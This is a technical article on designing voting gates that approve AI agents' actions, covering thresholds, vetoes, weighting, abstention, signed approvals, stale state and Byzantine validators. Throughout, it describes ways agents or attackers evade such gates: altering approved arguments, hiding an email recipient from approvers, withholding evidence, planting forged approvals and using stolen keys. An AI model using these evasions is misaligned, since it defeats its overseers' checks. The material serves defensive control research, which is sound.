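### Separate processes, similar mistakes

Process isolation does not make the validators' judgements independent. Three copies of a model can run in isolated containers without communicating and still make the same mistake, because they share their training and read the same evidence. In He and Yu's tests, a panel built from one compact model approved 21.0 per cent of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5 per cent for a single model that reviewed its own proposal. The difference is within the margin of error, and the single reviewer may have been a stronger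 model, but extra votes from the same model did not bring the rate close to zero.

A panel of different models provides fewer independent checks than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine gave about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges shared a prompt.

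## Counting the votes

The error rates of an n-of-m gate are easiest to calculate if the validators' mistakes are independent, meaning that one validator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Real validators often fail together, so the calculated rates are usually too low, but they still show how changing n and m affects the gate's errors.

### The two error rates

Let p be the chance that a validator approves an unsafe action, and r the chance that it rejects a safe one. Under a 2-of-3 rule, an unsafe action passes if exactly two validators approve it or if all three do. There are three possible pairs. With p = 0.1, the chance is

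3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

The gate therefore approves 2.8 per cent of unsafe actions, compared with 10 per cent for one validator alone. For other values of n and m, the calculation adds up the same kind of term for every number of approvals from n to m. A safe action fails when fewer than n validators approve it, which means that at least m − n + 1 reject it:

```
wrongful approval  = sum, for k from n to m, of
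                     C(m,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m−k)

wrongful rejection = sum, for k from m−n+1 to m, of
                     C(m,k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(m−k)
```

Here C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k validators out of m. With p = r = 0.1, the rates are:

| Rule | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | 10% | 10% |
| 1-of-3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
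| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 1-of-5 | 41.0% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41.0% |

With three validators, only the 2-of-3 rule makes both mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections less likely than with a single validator. With five, the 2-of-5, 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 rules all do. Adding validators makes mistaken approvals more likely under 1-of-m and mistaken rejections more likely under m-of-m, because each extra validator is another chance for that mistake.

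The five wrongful approval rates for the panel of five average exactly 10 per cent, the rate of one validator, because an action that k validators approve passes under exactly k of the m possible rules. The average approval rate over all the rules therefore equals the average validator's approval rate. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use this to prove that the best choice of n is never worse than a single validator, even if errors are correlated, though a bad choice can be much worse.

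A real validator's two error rates usually differ. The single model that He and Yu tested approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes and rejected 8.7 per cent of safe ones. Under a 2-of-3 rule, three independent validators with those rates would approve 9.0 per cent of unsafe changes and reject 2.1 per cent of safe ones. Under 3-of-3, they would approve 0.6 per cent and reject 23.9 per cent.

### Choosing n by the cost of each mistake

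Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe, and approving an unsafe action does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The table gives the expected results for five validators with 10 per cent error rates, counting the harm from one blocked safe action as 1.

| Rule | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 8.1 | 5 | 81,465 |
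| 3-of-5 | 0.86 | 85 | 8,645 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046 | 806 | 1,266 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001 | 4,054 | 4,064 |

The 4-of-5 rule is cheapest. Unanimity would prevent slightly more harm, but it would block two-fifths of all legitimate work.

The same answer follows from the borderline cases. Raising n from 3 to 4 changes the outcome only for actions with exactly three approvals. A safe action gets exactly three with a probability of 7.29 per cent and an unsafe one with a probability of 0.81 per cent, a ratio of 9 to 1. The stricter rule pays if unsafe actions matter more than nine times as much as safe ones, taking both their number and their cost into account. Li and Hai express this as

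```
κ = (share unsafe × cost of a wrongful approval)
    / (share safe × cost of a wrongful rejection)
```

In the example, κ is (0.01 × 10,000) / (0.99 × 1), or about 101. For independent validators, the best n is the smallest one for which

```
((1 − r) / p)^n × (r / (1 − p))^(m−n)  ≥  κ
```

If no n below m satisfies this, the gate should require unanimity. For the panel of five, the left side is 1/729, 1/9, 9 and 729 as n goes from 1 to 4, so n should be 4 when κ is 101. These values are so far apart that a rough estimate of the costs is enough. If one action in a hundred is unsafe, 4-of-5 is the best rule whenever a wrongful approval costs between about 900 and 72,000 times as much as a wrongful rejection.

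Li and Hai tested the choice of n on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which judged factual claims, maths solutions, short programs and answers to trivia-style questions. They set n for each panel on half of the items and measured the loss from its mistakes on the other half. Choosing n to minimise loss, assuming independent errors, lowered the average loss by 13 per cent compared with a simple majority. Allowing for correlated errors lowered it by a further 3 per cent of the simple-majority loss. None of the items were agents' actions, and κ never exceeded 4, so the test provides little evidence about gates where one mistake can be ruinous.

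### Checks that answer different questions

These calculations assume that every validator checks the same thing. Suppose instead that a gate has one schema check, one policy check and one risk check, and uses a 2-of-3 rule. An agent requests read access to a staging database for a contractor's account. The schema check approves the request because it is well formed, and the risk check approves it because the access is easy to revoke and exposes nothing confidential. The policy check rejects it because company policy bars contractors from that database. The gate grants the access by two votes to one, although no validator made a mistake.

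The repair is to make each kind of check a separate condition and to count votes only among validators that answer the same question. A gate with three language models that judge whether an action is safe in context could use this rule:

```
approve if   the schema check passes
       and   the policy check passes
       and   the risk score is below the refusal threshold
       and   at least 2 of the 3 models approve
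```

The next table compares this rule with counting the schema check, the policy check and the three models together. It assumes the two programs apply their rules perfectly and all the actions stay below the refusal threshold. Each model has a 10 per cent chance of approving the backup deletion and a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a safe action. Each has a 90 per cent chance of approving the contractor's access, which it treats as safe.

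| Rule | Backup deletion approved | Forbidden access approved | Safe action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5, counted together | 27.1% | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| 4-of-5, counted together | 2.8% | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| 5-of-5, counted together | 0.1% | 0% | 27.1% |
| Separate conditions, 2-of-3 models | 2.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

When both programs approve, a 4-of-5 count gives the same results as the separate conditions, because the gate still needs two of the models. When one program objects, however, the other four votes can still approve the action. A joint count can enforce the policy reliably only by requiring unanimity, and then any one model can block a safe action.

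Separate conditions also have a drawback, because each one adds its own wrongful rejections. If the policy check wrongly rejected 2 per cent of safe actions and the panel of models 2.8 per cent, the whole gate would block 4.7 per cent of them.

In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) makes the same distinction between hard requirements and preferences. Permission, budget and the quality of the evidence are hard requirements, and a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. Weighted scores are still useful for choosing among actions that meet all the requirements. The principle is older than AI agents and appears in XACML, a standard language for access policies, as "deny-overrides".

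To apply such a rule, the gate must identify the kind of check that produced each vote. In *RAILS* (2026), a protocol for commerce between AI agents, every verdict carries a role tag, such as "policy checker" or "semantic judge".

Requiring approvals from several kinds of check is weaker than requiring every kind to pass. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate with seven evaluators: two for policy, two for the state of dependent systems, one for risk, one that simulates the effects, and one that brings in a person. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two of these classes, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three. The two policy evaluators, the risk evaluator and the simulator are enough to approve a high-risk change, so it could pass even if both dependency evaluators found that it would break something, unless the gate's separate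 limit on rejections stopped it. He and Yu close this gap by giving the dependency and human evaluators a veto, but only for resources that someone has marked as protected.

### When a veto helps

A veto makes one validator's approval necessary, however many others approve. This is a poor tradeoff if all the validators do the same job equally well. Suppose one of three validators with 10 per cent error rates gets a veto under a 2-of-3 rule. An unsafe action now needs approval from that validator and at least one other, so wrongful approvals fall from 2.8 to 1.9 per cent. But wrongful rejections rise from 2.8 to 10.9 per cent, because a single mistake by the veto holder blocks a safe action.

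The result is very different when the veto holder has information that the others lack. Suppose only the recovery validator has the list of restore points. It rejects the backup deletion 90 per cent of the time, while each of the other two validators approves the deletion 90 per cent of the time. The deletion then passes 82.8 per cent of the time without a veto and 9.9 per cent of the time with one.

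He and Yu measured the effect of vetoes by switching them off in their prototype. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.3 to 3.7 per cent, while wrongful rejections fell from 3.1 to 2.6 per cent. The vetoes had therefore prevented about 20 unsafe approvals in 600 trials and caused about six wrongful rejections in 1,250. The test favoured vetoes because the dangers it included matched the validators' specialised roles.

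An attacker who controls the veto holder still cannot approve anything alone, but can block everything.

### Who decides when votes have weights

A gate can also give some validators more weight than others. The effect depends on the threshold as much as on the weights. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the possible outcomes are:

| Threshold | Approvals that are enough | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The large validator, or both small ones | The large one can pass an action alone |
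| 3 | The large validator | The small ones have no influence |
| 4 | The large validator and either small one | The large one has a veto |
| 5 | All three | Each has a veto |

At a threshold of 3, the gate has three validators but works as if it had only one. Designers can check for such cases by testing each combination of approvals.

Besanson shows that a weighted sum can overrule a validator exactly when the combined weight of the others reaches the threshold. With equal weights, every validator can be sure of blocking an action only if approval must be unanimous. Besanson also tried 264 combinations of weights and thresholds on three checks. In the worst case, the weighted sum allowed 48 of the 98 combinations of verdicts in which at least one check had held the action back.

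For independent validators, both *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derive log(a / (1 − a)) as the best weight for a validator that is right with probability a. A validator that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time gets 0.85. The better validator should therefore prevail against two weaker ones, but not against three. A validator that does no better than chance gets no weight. If all the validators are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the best rule is a plain count.

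This formula assumes that a judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe actions. If it is not, its approvals and rejections need different weights, which follow from the same reasoning:

```
an approval adds           log((1 − r) / p)
a rejection subtracts      log((1 − p) / r)
```

Suppose a schema check approves 99 per cent of safe actions and 97 per cent of unsafe ones. Its approval has a weight of only 0.02, because nearly everything passes, but its rejection has a weight of 1.10. A plain 2-of-3 count treats that approval as equal to any other, which is why it goes wrong when the checks differ. A policy check that never rejects a permissible action has an r of 0, so its rejection has infinite weight, which makes it a veto.

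Weights help most when validators differ widely in quality. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six independent judges. When some were weak, estimated weights raised accuracy from 59.7 to 72.6 per cent in one set-up and from 52.0 to 61.1 per cent in another. The weights made little difference when all six judges were strong.

Real panels have gained less from weighting. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weighting nine models by accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent on one dataset and did not change it on three others. The paper attributes this to the models' shared errors, which no weighting can remove.

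### He and Yu's admission rule

The rule in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* approves an action only if six conditions hold:

1. The votes come from exactly the validators that a fixed selection procedure picks for this action.
2. No two of them have made the same mistakes too often in the past.
3. The weighted approvals reach a threshold that rises with the risk score.
4. No validator with a veto has rejected the action with enough confidence.
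5. Every signature is valid.
6. All the votes refer to the same action, evidence and version of the system's state.

For the third condition, the gate multiplies each approving validator's weight by its corrected confidence and adds the results. The table applies this to the backup deletion, using invented numbers and a panel of seven validators, two of which have the database role.

| Validator | Weight | Vote | Confidence | Contribution |
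|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.0 | approve | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kubernetes operations | 1.0 | approve | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Database, first | 1.5 | approve | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Database, second | 1.5 | approve | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Access and compliance | 1.0 | approve | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cost and reliability | 0.5 | approve | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Backup and recovery | 1.5 | reject | 0.95 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **5.30** |

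If the threshold is 4.5, the deletion has more than enough support, and only the veto stops it. A rejection subtracts nothing from the total, so if the recovery validator's confidence were too low for a veto, its rejection would have no effect.

The gate adds up the validators' contributions instead of averaging them, so the threshold also has to suit the size of the panel. In He and Yu's tests, 164 of the 400 actions went to two validators, 147 to four and 89 to seven. If every validator has a weight of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, a threshold of 1.8 requires approval from both members of a panel of two, but from any two members of a panel of seven. A threshold can also be high enough to block an action that every validator approves. With the same weights, seven approvals at a confidence of 0.6 add up to 4.2, which would not meet a threshold of 4.5.

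The confidence factor also differs from the log-odds weights, which would give no weight to an approval with a confidence of 0.5 because it is no better than a coin toss. The factor counts that approval half as much as a certain one, so enough such approvals can carry an action past the threshold.

Under the first condition, the control software cannot keep collecting votes until it has enough approvals. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification for human sign-off, similarly counts only distinct approvers with distinct keys and permitted roles, so a person who signs twice supplies one approval.

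### Validators that cannot tell

Votes in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* are either approvals or rejections. If the list of restore points is missing, the recovery validator cannot report that it is unable to judge the deletion. A cautious validator would reject it, but probably with too little confidence for the rejection to count as a veto. The other six validators could then approve the deletion even though none of them had checked the backups.

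*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* adds abstention as a third option for validators. The gate rejects an action if a validator with a veto rejects it or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit. It approves the action if neither happens and there are enough approvals. Otherwise, it escalates the decision. An action with two approvals, one rejection and four abstentions would normally go to a person instead of failing.

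How the gate counts abstentions affects both error rates. Suppose one of three validators abstains under a 2-of-3 rule, and the other two each have an error rate of 10 per cent. If the gate still requires two approvals, it approves 1 per cent of unsafe actions and blocks 19 per cent of safe ones. If it requires only one approval, it approves 19 per cent of unsafe actions and blocks 1 per cent of safe ones. Keeping n fixed is therefore safer, and escalation can recover some of the safe actions that the gate blocks.

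Rules that count only the votes cast are riskier. The weighted scheme in *Structural Patterns* approves an action if the sum of confidence times vote is above zero. If abstentions count as zero, one low-confidence approval is enough when everyone else abstains. The guide lists a minimum number of participants as a separate scheme, but a weighted vote needs that safeguard too. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) has a similar gap. Its rule approves an action if every vote received is an approval, rejects it if there is a veto, and sends it to a person in any other case, including when no votes arrive. If one of two verifiers does not answer, the other's approval satisfies the rule as written.

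An agent could also exploit abstentions by withholding evidence. *Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore lets a check abstain only if it was called incorrectly or if a reference file it depends on is missing or unreadable. If the agent's own submission is empty or malformed, the check must reject it. By this standard, a check could abstain if the control software failed to supply a list of restore points, but it would have to reject an empty evidence field from the agent.

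An abstention from a mandatory check has to stop the action, because no other check can replace a mandatory one. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking financial agents, accepts a result only if every required check passes. It rejects a result only if a deterministic check proves a violation, and abstains in all other cases, including when only a learned model finds a problem. Abstention and rejection both stop the action, but they call for different responses. After an abstention on the backup deletion, the control software could fetch the missing list and run the check again, whereas a rejection would mean the agent had to find another way to free the disk space.

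## Tying the approval to the action that runs

Suppose the agent proposes to delete files older than 30 days from `/backups/historical/`, and every validator correctly approves. If the agent can change the path to `/backups/active/` before the tool runs, the gate lets through an action that no validator examined. Each approval therefore has to identify the exact action it covers, and the gate has to check that the action about to run matches it.

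Many agent frameworks do not ensure that the action that runs is the one that was approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audits how ten frameworks handle an action awaiting approval. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which the researchers could measure the link between approval and action, four let someone change the arguments after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments the saved session contains when it resumes. By the researchers' reading, none of the frameworks produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify.

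Approvers also need to see the real action, not just the agent's description of it. In one test, an agent that was told to email a report to the user's boss added a hidden second recipient and left it out of its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the description, but all refused the action when they saw a summary that trusted software had generated from the actual call. Across all the attacks the models were shown, such summaries raised the share caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

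### What a vote record contains

A vote record is a signed statement of how a validator voted and the exact action it voted on. It identifies the action by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the action's canonical form. Changing one character of the action changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another action with the same hash.

The table shows what a record for the pruning request might contain, with invented values.

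| Field | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Approve | Someone turns a rejection into an approval |
| Hash of the action | Fingerprint of the pruning request | Substitution: the agent gets approval for one directory and empties another |
| Hash of the evidence | Fingerprint of the disk readings and stated reason | Someone combines votes that rest on different evidence |
| State version | 4112 | Stale approval: the system has changed since the vote |
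| Validator's identity and role | recovery-1, backup and recovery | Double counting: one validator supplies two approvals |
| Expiry | 02:15 | An unused approval stays valid indefinitely |
| Signature | Made with recovery-1's private key | Forgery: the agent writes its own approval |

The signature has to cover all the other fields, because an attacker could change any field it left out.

He and Yu's record contains everything in the table except an expiry time, and adds the validator's confidence and reason. Their state version is a counter that the control software raises whenever the system changes, which makes older votes invalid. If the system did not change for days, an unused approval would remain valid for all of that time. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026), a draft specification for human approvals, includes a validity period. It also includes the intended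 recipient, so that an approval meant for one system does not work on another.

The evidence hash in He and Yu's vote record covers what the agent supplied, but not the state file that each validator also reads from the control software. The record identifies that file only by version number, so an auditor could not tell from the record whether the file omitted the list of restore points.

### How the gate checks the votes

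In He and Yu's design, the control software bundles the votes into a proof and sends it to the gate with the action. To check the result independently, the gate reruns the panel selection procedure and retests all six conditions of the admission rule. It verifies the signatures with the validators' public keys from its own registry and ignores any keys in the proof. It also confirms that no administrative freeze is in force and that the requester has permission to change the resource.

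The proof includes the approval thresholds, but the validators do not sign them. The gate therefore needs its own trusted copy of the thresholds. Otherwise, compromised control software could submit genuine votes with a lower threshold.

In the prototype, Kubernetes passes each requested change to the gate, with the approved contract and the proof attached as annotations. The steps He and Yu list for this gate do not include comparing the request with the attached contract. Without that comparison, a request could carry a valid approval for one change and make a different one. Kodathala and colleagues avoid this problem in their gateway, which stores the proposed call when it arrives and runs that copy after approval. The agent sends back only an identifier. If it also sends arguments that differ from the stored ones, the gateway rejects the call.

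Signatures also need a defined purpose. *ZeroGate* (2026) adds a fixed label to the data it signs, so that a signature made with the same key for something else cannot pass as an approval.

A panel of seven produces seven signatures, which He and Yu combine into one aggregate signature using a scheme called BLS. Each BLS signature is a point on an elliptic curve, and adding the seven points gives a single point of the same size. The gate checks that point against all seven public keys and vote records in one equation, which fails if anyone has altered a record.

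Aggregating the signatures saves little space, because the gate still needs every vote record. In He and Yu's *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* prototype, the median vote was 0.9 kilobytes, while a BLS signature is typically under 0.1. The control software also can't tell from a failed aggregate which signature was bad, so it verifies each one before combining them. An attacker who registers a public key computed from other validators' keys may be able to forge an aggregate, so each validator must prove at registration that it holds the matching private key.

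These checks don't help if the agent can reach the tool by another route. The security argument in He and Yu assumes that the environment blocks every change that does not come from the control software's account. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, a broker issues a temporary credential after each approval. The credential permits one action on one resource and, for destructive actions, lasts a median of 300 seconds. An ordinary standing credential in the same simulated environment allowed changes to 450 resources on average.

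In a test by He and Yu, the broker refused all 300 attempts to use an approved credential for a different action or resource, or after it had expired. When they replaced the temporary credentials with standing ones, all 300 could go ahead. They describe this as a test that the mechanism works as designed, not as evidence about attacks in the open world.

### When the system changes after the vote

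Suppose the validators approve deleting one set of restore points because a second set exists on another volume. Before the gate acts, another process removes the second set. The signatures are genuine and the action is unchanged, but running it would now destroy the last restore points. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied it in language-model agents.

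He and Yu's state version detects the change, but a single counter for the whole system also rises after unrelated changes. A high-risk panel takes a median of 4.12 seconds. If changes arrive at random, once a second on average, the chance that nothing changes during a vote of that length is e^(−4.12), or about 1.6 per cent. The gate would need about 60 panels, at 8 cents each, for every action it carried out.

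He and Yu therefore keep separate counters for parts of the system, such as a namespace or a database cluster. If 100 parts share the same changes equally, the chance that a vote stays valid rises to 96 per cent, and actions on different parts can proceed in parallel. However, if the second set of restore points belongs to a different part, removing it would leave the first volume's counter unchanged, and the gate would accept the old votes.

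Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three checks at the moment of execution. Using a PostgreSQL database and sixteen kinds of infrastructure change, they altered the data just before the agent's write. Some alterations made the action unsafe and others were harmless. They also tested five hazards that the written safety conditions did not cover.

| Check at execution | Actions blocked after a harmless change | Uncovered hazards missed |
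|---|---|---|
| One version number for the whole system | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| A version number for each record | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| The safety conditions, evaluated again | 0% | 5 of 5 |

All three checks stopped every unsafe write that the written conditions covered. Without a check, 45.5 per cent of attempts ended in an unsafe write. The rate was the same when the software checked and then wrote in a separate step, because the data changed in between. The check and the write therefore have to be one indivisible operation.

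The two hazards that every check missed involved other tables. In one, a new job started to depend on a file just before the agent deleted it. Even with an added search for such dependencies, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials when the job and the deletion overlapped. Zheng and colleagues made both operations lock the file's record first, which stopped all 100 deletions and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

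In a busy system, version checks block much legitimate work. With sixteen processes each making 20 changes a second, 70 per cent of them harmless, agents safely completed 77.8 per cent of attempts when the database rechecked the conditions. They completed 33.5 per cent with a version number for each record and 3.5 per cent with a single version number.

The control software should record the version number itself. When the agent's model supplied it, 4.9 per cent of attempts led to an unsafe write, because some models gave a different number from the one they had seen. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number in 43.7 per cent of its proposals. When the software recorded the number, no unsafe writes occurred.

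Re-evaluating conditions works for rules that a program can apply, but a gate cannot run a language model's deliberation inside a database transaction. *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that earlier work re-checks data and permissions, but that a model's judgement that an action is acceptable can also go out of date. A gate could re-evaluate conditions for the checks its rules cover and use version numbers for the records that the model validators read.

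The information an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it tries the unsafe action again. Zheng and colleagues' agents did so in 48.2 per cent of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 1.6 per cent when the message named the failed condition and its current value.

### Using an approval only once

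An attacker, or an agent that has lost track of its progress, may submit an approved action a second time. If the first execution incremented He and Yu's counter, the counter prevents this. A payment through an outside service might not increment it, so the gate also needs a one-time identifier for each approval and a lasting record of the identifiers already used.

In five of the frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues audited, an approval worked only once in normal use, but the action ran again if someone restored the session to an earlier saved state. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) guards against a similar problem by writing each identifier to disk before accepting the request, so that a restart does not erase the record. *Agenra* (2026) uses up the approval even if the tool reports a failure. This is sensible for payments, because a bank may complete a transfer but lose the connection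 before confirming it. However, a legitimate retry then needs a new approval.

### A draft for human approvals

Schrock's EP-QUORUM applies many of the same ideas to people. It is an individual Internet-Draft that no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has adopted. Version 04, dated 6 September 2026, has an intended status of "Informational" and expires on 10 March 2027. The draft has no publication stream and is not a standard.

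| | He and Yu's proof | EP-QUORUM |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Language models with assigned roles | People, with keys on their own devices |
| Rule | Weighted approvals, with vetoes | n distinct people from a list, in a fixed order if required |
| What each vote covers | Action, evidence and state version | Action and approval policy |
| Time limit | Until the state version changes | By default, within 15 minutes of the first signature |
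| Signatures | Combined into one | Separate |

Because each person signs a hash of the approval policy, nobody can reuse the signature under a weaker policy. But the draft's checks don't cover the state of the system, so an approval could become outdated within the 15 minutes. Schrock describes a passed check as evidence of approval, not a complete decision to authorise the action.

Version 04 also fixes a flaw in ordered approvals, which are meant to show that a senior official signed after a junior one. In earlier versions, the second person signed a hash of the document that the first person was due to sign. Anyone could prepare that document in advance, so the two could sign in reverse order. The second person now signs a hash of the first person's completed approval, which includes the first person's signature and so cannot exist until that person has signed. The new method has no formal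 proof, and the same team wrote all three programs that test it.

The draft cannot ensure that people understand what they sign. The software that collects approvals could show each person a different description of the action. Schrock suggests recording how long each person took, because approving a request moments after opening it is a sign of careless review.

### When an attacker has the signing key

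A valid signature proves only that someone used the key. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker has the key. Each task passed from a supervisor to a researcher, a validator and then an executor, which could change a database of email records. The researcher and validator ran on Gemma 4 31B. The executor required a signed, single-use token valid only for that task, and it also checked the action against a separate policy.

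In the first attack, a malicious routine replaced the validator and forged its approval. Without the executor's two checks, all the unsafe actions ran. With both checks, none did, although the attacker still bypassed the validator every time. The researchers then tested each check separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, but the token check alone stopped none because the attacker could sign a valid token. This comparison used a single run of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

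The second attack planted a forged approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. No unsafe action went through, even without the executor's checks, because the validator treated the claim as suspicious. The forged approvals also led the validator to block 49.1 per cent of safe tasks in the runs with the executor's checks on. A filter that removed forged approvals from the text reduced this to 7.4 per cent. With the filter, the validator approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the executor stopped them.

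In the main runs, the policy copied the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe. A second, hand-written policy did not use the labels but agreed with them on all 60 tasks. The results therefore show that a separate policy check still works after an attacker steals the key, but they do not show that it can recognise an unfamiliar danger. The policy in the backup example allows deletion of the last restore points, so it would not stop an attacker who had enough validators' keys.

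Safin and colleagues' tokens use one shared secret to both create and verify signatures, so an attacker can steal it from either the signer or the verifier. With public-key signatures such as He and Yu's, the gate holds only public keys, which cannot create a vote. If each validator also has its own private key, an attacker who steals one key can forge only that validator's vote.

Specialised hardware can make a signing key much harder to steal. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a system that keeps it in a device that signs on request but never releases the key. A hijacked agent can still request a signature on the wrong document. When the operator knows the document in advance, the system stores its hash before the agent starts work and refuses to sign anything else. Otherwise, a person has to approve the request. A language model that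 checked requests could not replace these safeguards, because it was given the file name but not the contents. When the attacker named the wrong file "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the model approved it in all 60 trials.

### Approved actions with unapproved effects

Even if the gate runs exactly the approved action, the action can change more than the validators expected. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent approved to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The update sets off a database trigger (a rule that runs automatically after certain changes), which creates a notification. The command matches the approval and reports success, but the notification is a lasting change that nobody approved.

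The EffectMatch system compares the approved changes with the actual ones. Before execution, the application lists the changes it accepts. EffectMatch then runs the command inside a database transaction, which the database can still undo, and records every change, including those made by triggers. It makes the changes permanent only if they match the list exactly. In the invoice example, it cancels both the change to the payment status and the notification, and blocks later steps that depend on the payment.

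In tests on three public database tasks, the researchers added triggers that caused an extra write, removed a row or altered a value. A rule that inspected only the command allowed all 27 faulty runs, while EffectMatch rejected them all. On twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, it rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result and accepted all 36 correct ones. Cancelling a task whenever a tool reported an error missed most of these faults, because the tools usually reported success. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and knew the correct result of each task, so the tests do not show how often such effects occur in practice or how hard it is to write the lists.

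The method is weaker for actions that a system cannot undo. After an email or an outside payment, EffectMatch can only inspect the result and stop the steps that depend on it. It also assumes the approved list is correct. If the validators had approved the removal of every file in `/backups/active/`, the deletion would match the list and EffectMatch would not reverse it.

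## Tolerating compromised, mistaken and silent validators

An attacker who steals a validator's key, or plants text that controls its verdict, gains a vote that passes every signature check. Isolation and separate keys confine the attacker to that one vote, as in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for approving agents' changes to infrastructure. Other validators may be uncompromised but wrong, or fail to answer. The values of n and m determine how many compromised, mistaken or silent validators a gate can tolerate.

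### The bound for a gate with a trusted counter

Suppose that up to f of the m validators are Byzantine, and that a trusted gate discards invalid votes and counts each validator once. If all f approve an unsafe action, they cannot pass it alone as long as n is at least f + 1. If all f reject a safe action or stay silent, the other m − f validators can still approve it as long as n is at most m − f. Together, these conditions give

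f + 1 ≤ n ≤ m − f, and therefore m ≥ 2f + 1.

With five validators, the possible rules are:

| Rule | Compromised validators that still cannot pass an action alone | Silent or hostile validators the gate can work without |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2-of-5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | 4 | 0 |

Only 3-of-5 survives two Byzantine validators in both respects. A sixth validator would not raise that number, because surviving three takes seven.

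Under a 3-of-5 rule, two compromised validators cannot approve an unsafe action alone, but they need only one honest validator to approve it by mistake. If each honest validator independently approves 10 per cent of unsafe actions, the gate will approve 27.1 per cent of them, compared with 0.86 per cent if no validators are compromised. A 4-of-5 rule would reduce the 27.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent, but the two compromised validators could then block every action by withholding approval.

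*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which describes a language for controlling software development by agents, simulated five validators, some of them compromised so that they always approved. With two compromised, bad work passed 2.2 per cent of the time under a majority rule and 1.2 per cent under a two-thirds rule (4-of-5). Under unanimity, it passed 2.2 per cent of the time with three compromised and 14.8 per cent with four. These rates are low partly because any validator can veto, so a single honest validator that detects bad work can stop it.

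### When the gate needs 3f + 1

The 2f + 1 bound depends on one trusted counter. If several machines instead each hold a copy of the system and act as soon as they see enough signed approvals, a Byzantine validator can send them conflicting messages.

For example, suppose a database has two sets of restore points, A and B, and deleting either one is safe while the other remains. Three validators use a 2-of-3 rule, and each honest validator signs only one of the two deletions. Validator 1 approves deleting A, validator 2 approves deleting B, and validator 3, which is compromised, signs both. One machine now has two approvals for deleting A, and another has two for deleting B. If both machines act, no restore points remain, although neither honest validator made a mistake.

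To prevent this, any two groups of n validators must share at least one honest member, which would not sign both deletions. Two groups of n drawn from m validators share at least 2n − m members. Since up to f of these may be Byzantine, 2n − m must be at least f + 1. The honest validators must also be able to approve an action without the others, so n can be at most m − f. Combining the two conditions gives m ≥ 3f + 1. To tolerate one Byzantine validator, the system needs four validators and a 3-of-4 rule.

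*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) uses this bound for a group of agents that certifies its own decisions over a network with unpredictable delays. Stronger assumptions about the network can lower the bound. The system in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) also has no trusted counter, but it needs only an honest majority because it assumes a known maximum delay and a broadcast method that prevents a sender from giving different members different messages.

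A single gate avoids the problem because it handles one action at a time. Deleting A changes the state version, which invalidates the votes for deleting B. However, the whole system then depends on the gate. No actions can run if it stops, and an attacker who controls it can ignore the votes.

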